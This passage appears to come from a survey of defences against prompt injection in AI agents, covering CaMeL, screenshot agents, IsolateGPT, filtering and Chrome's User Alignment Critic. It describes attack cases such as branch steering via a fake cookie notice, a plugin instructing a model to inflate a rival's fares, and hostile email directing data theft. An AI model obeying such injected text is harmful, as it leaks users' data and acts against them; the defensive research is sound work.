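4. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the outsider.

Each agent followed CaMeL's design, but the untrusted text became a trusted request when one agent passed it to another. The researchers' solution sends instructions and data through separate channels. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. They ran these tests without rules on the data, so a suitable email rule might have stopped the demonstrated attack. The separate channels also reduced task completion, though only modestly for the strongest models.

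CaMeL does not suit some tasks. If the user says "do whatever the meeting notes ask", the planner can't write the steps without reading the notes. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on agent designs that openly trade generality for safety by deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Agents that work from screenshots

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before choosing each click, but CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program that covers the screens it might encounter. For example, the program can check whether a cookie notice is visible and close it if so. A separate vision model examines the screenshot, and the interpreter follows the branch that matches the model's answer.

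These programs are much longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a collection of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved without protection, the protected agent solved 62 (57%) by that measure and 31 (28%) in a single attempt. The single-attempt rate is a better guide to everyday use, because a user may not know which attempt worked and can't safely repeat a purchase or an email five times.

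The paper also reports a 19% improvement for a small open model, UI-TARS, but the protected agent had three attempts at each task. With one attempt, it solved 51 of the 339 automatically scored tasks, compared with about 60 for the unprotected model. Protection also raised token use by 88%.

Attackers can still mislead the vision model. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program included a step to close such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and reached the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*, because the attacker chooses between steps the planner wrote.

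Branch steering is hard to prevent with a rule because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. `send_email` always sends an email, but a click may close a notice, delete a file or open a hostile site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm the result, but found attacks that got past both checks.

Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, co-wrote both *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and this paper. The tests by Garby and colleagues are therefore more independent, although that team was also promoting its own design.

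### IsolateGPT: one environment for each plugin

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) protects plugins from one another, which CaMeL was not designed to do. It assumes that any plugin may be hostile or may read hostile text. Three of the five researchers had earlier surveyed the plugin store for ChatGPT, in which all enabled plugins shared one conversation.

In IsolateGPT, each plugin has its own process, memory and instance of a language model. Plugins can exchange messages only through a central *hub*, where ordinary software passes the messages on. If the user asks to email a report stored on a cloud drive, the exchange works like this:

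1. The hub's planning model chooses the email plugin. With the user's permission, the hub sends it the request.
2. The email plugin needs the report, so it asks the hub for a way to fetch files. The hub replies with the required message format.
3. The email plugin fills in a request, and the user approves it.
4. The hub passes the request to the cloud-drive plugin.
5. The cloud-drive plugin returns the file through the hub, again with the user's approval.

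The hub also compares each request with the plan it made before any plugin ran. If the plan did not include the exchange, the approval dialog shows a warning.

This arrangement stops one plugin from changing another's results. In one test, a ride-booking plugin called Quick Ride instructed the model to add $10 to every fare from its competitor, Metro Hail. The instruction worked when the plugins shared one model. With IsolateGPT, it reached only Quick Ride's model, and Metro Hail's fares stayed the same.

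Isolation also makes it harder to steal data through a second plugin. In another test, a hostile email contained instructions to take a confidential document from Google Drive, but the email plugin could not reach the drive without the user's consent. Isolation would also have hindered the WebPilot and Zapier attack, because text fetched by WebPilot could not have made Zapier read the mailbox without the user's permission.

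The researchers also ran 1,598 attacks against versions of their system with and without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to an approval dialog, which always included a warning. The researchers did not test how many people would approve those requests, so 7.6% is not an attack success rate.

Isolation did not reduce the number of correct answers to requests that used plugins, but it took more time. The increases below are in average time.

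| Type of request | Number | Without isolation | With isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One plugin | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several plugins | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several plugins working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time for about three-quarters of requests, but many of those requests used no plugin. Requests with several plugins took about twice as long. The test approved every permission automatically, so these figures exclude the time a person would need to read the dialogs. On a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. Faster and cheaper models have since reduced the absolute time and cost.

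IsolateGPT does not aim to stop attacks that stay inside one plugin. The GitHub attack needed only one server, which could read both the hostile issue and the private files. IsolateGPT would still ask the user before an irreversible action, but this would only help if the user noticed the problem.

*ACE* (2025) found that malicious plugins could also use their descriptions and outputs to interfere with IsolateGPT's planning and execution. It proposes making the plan from trusted information alone, which brings its design closer to CaMeL's.

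### Training and filtering as alternatives

Developers can also try to prevent the deception itself. They may train a model to ignore instructions in data, or use a filter that removes suspicious text before the model reads it. Other methods mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. With all of these methods, the agent can still change its plan as it learns more, which CaMeL largely prevents.

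| Approach | What stops an attack | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's learned tendency to ignore instructions in data | The attacker finds wording that still persuades the model |
| Filtering | A detector or a model that cleans the text | The filter misses the attack |
| IsolateGPT | Separate environments and user approval | The user approves a harmful exchange, or the attack needs only one plugin |
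| CaMeL | A program written before the agent reads untrusted text, with rules for each call | The data is false, a rule is too loose or the plugin is hostile |

A good benchmark score does not show that a filter is as secure as a fixed program. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a simple filter matched or exceeded CaMeL's security on AgentDojo with far fewer input tokens. But Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add attacks tailored to each defence. Defences based on training or filtering have proved fragile under such adaptive attacks. Anthropic's browser tests show that newer models resist known attacks much better, but attackers can keep changing their wording.

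### Why developers combine defences

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends using both fixed controls and detectors. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* argues that fixed controls alone may make agents less useful, while detectors alone miss some attacks. For example, a detector might catch a false summary that CaMeL's rules allow, and a rule might stop an email that the detector had classified as harmless.

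This argument is strongest when the layers fail for different reasons. If a filter and a model are trained on the same known attacks, both may miss a new one, so the second layer could add little. A limit on where the agent can send data would still apply even if both missed the attack.

Google has put a partial version of CaMeL's idea into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action the browser agent proposes. The critic receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it rejects actions that do not serve the user's request. Google Cloud lists the critic among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature.

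CaMeL's guarantee does not apply to Chrome, because Chrome's planning model still reads web pages and chooses its next action based on their content. Hostile text can therefore change the plan, and the user's safety then depends on the critic's judgement and the other layers. However, choosing actions this way lets the agent respond to unexpected pages without planning every branch in advance.

Chrome's other layers include a detector for hostile text, user confirmation before purchases and messages, and limits on which sites the agent can use for a task. The full design for these limits separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. At launch, Parker writes, Chrome used a simpler version with a single list of sites where the agent could read, click and type. He gives no attack success rates for the critic or the combined system, but says Google will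 pay outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.
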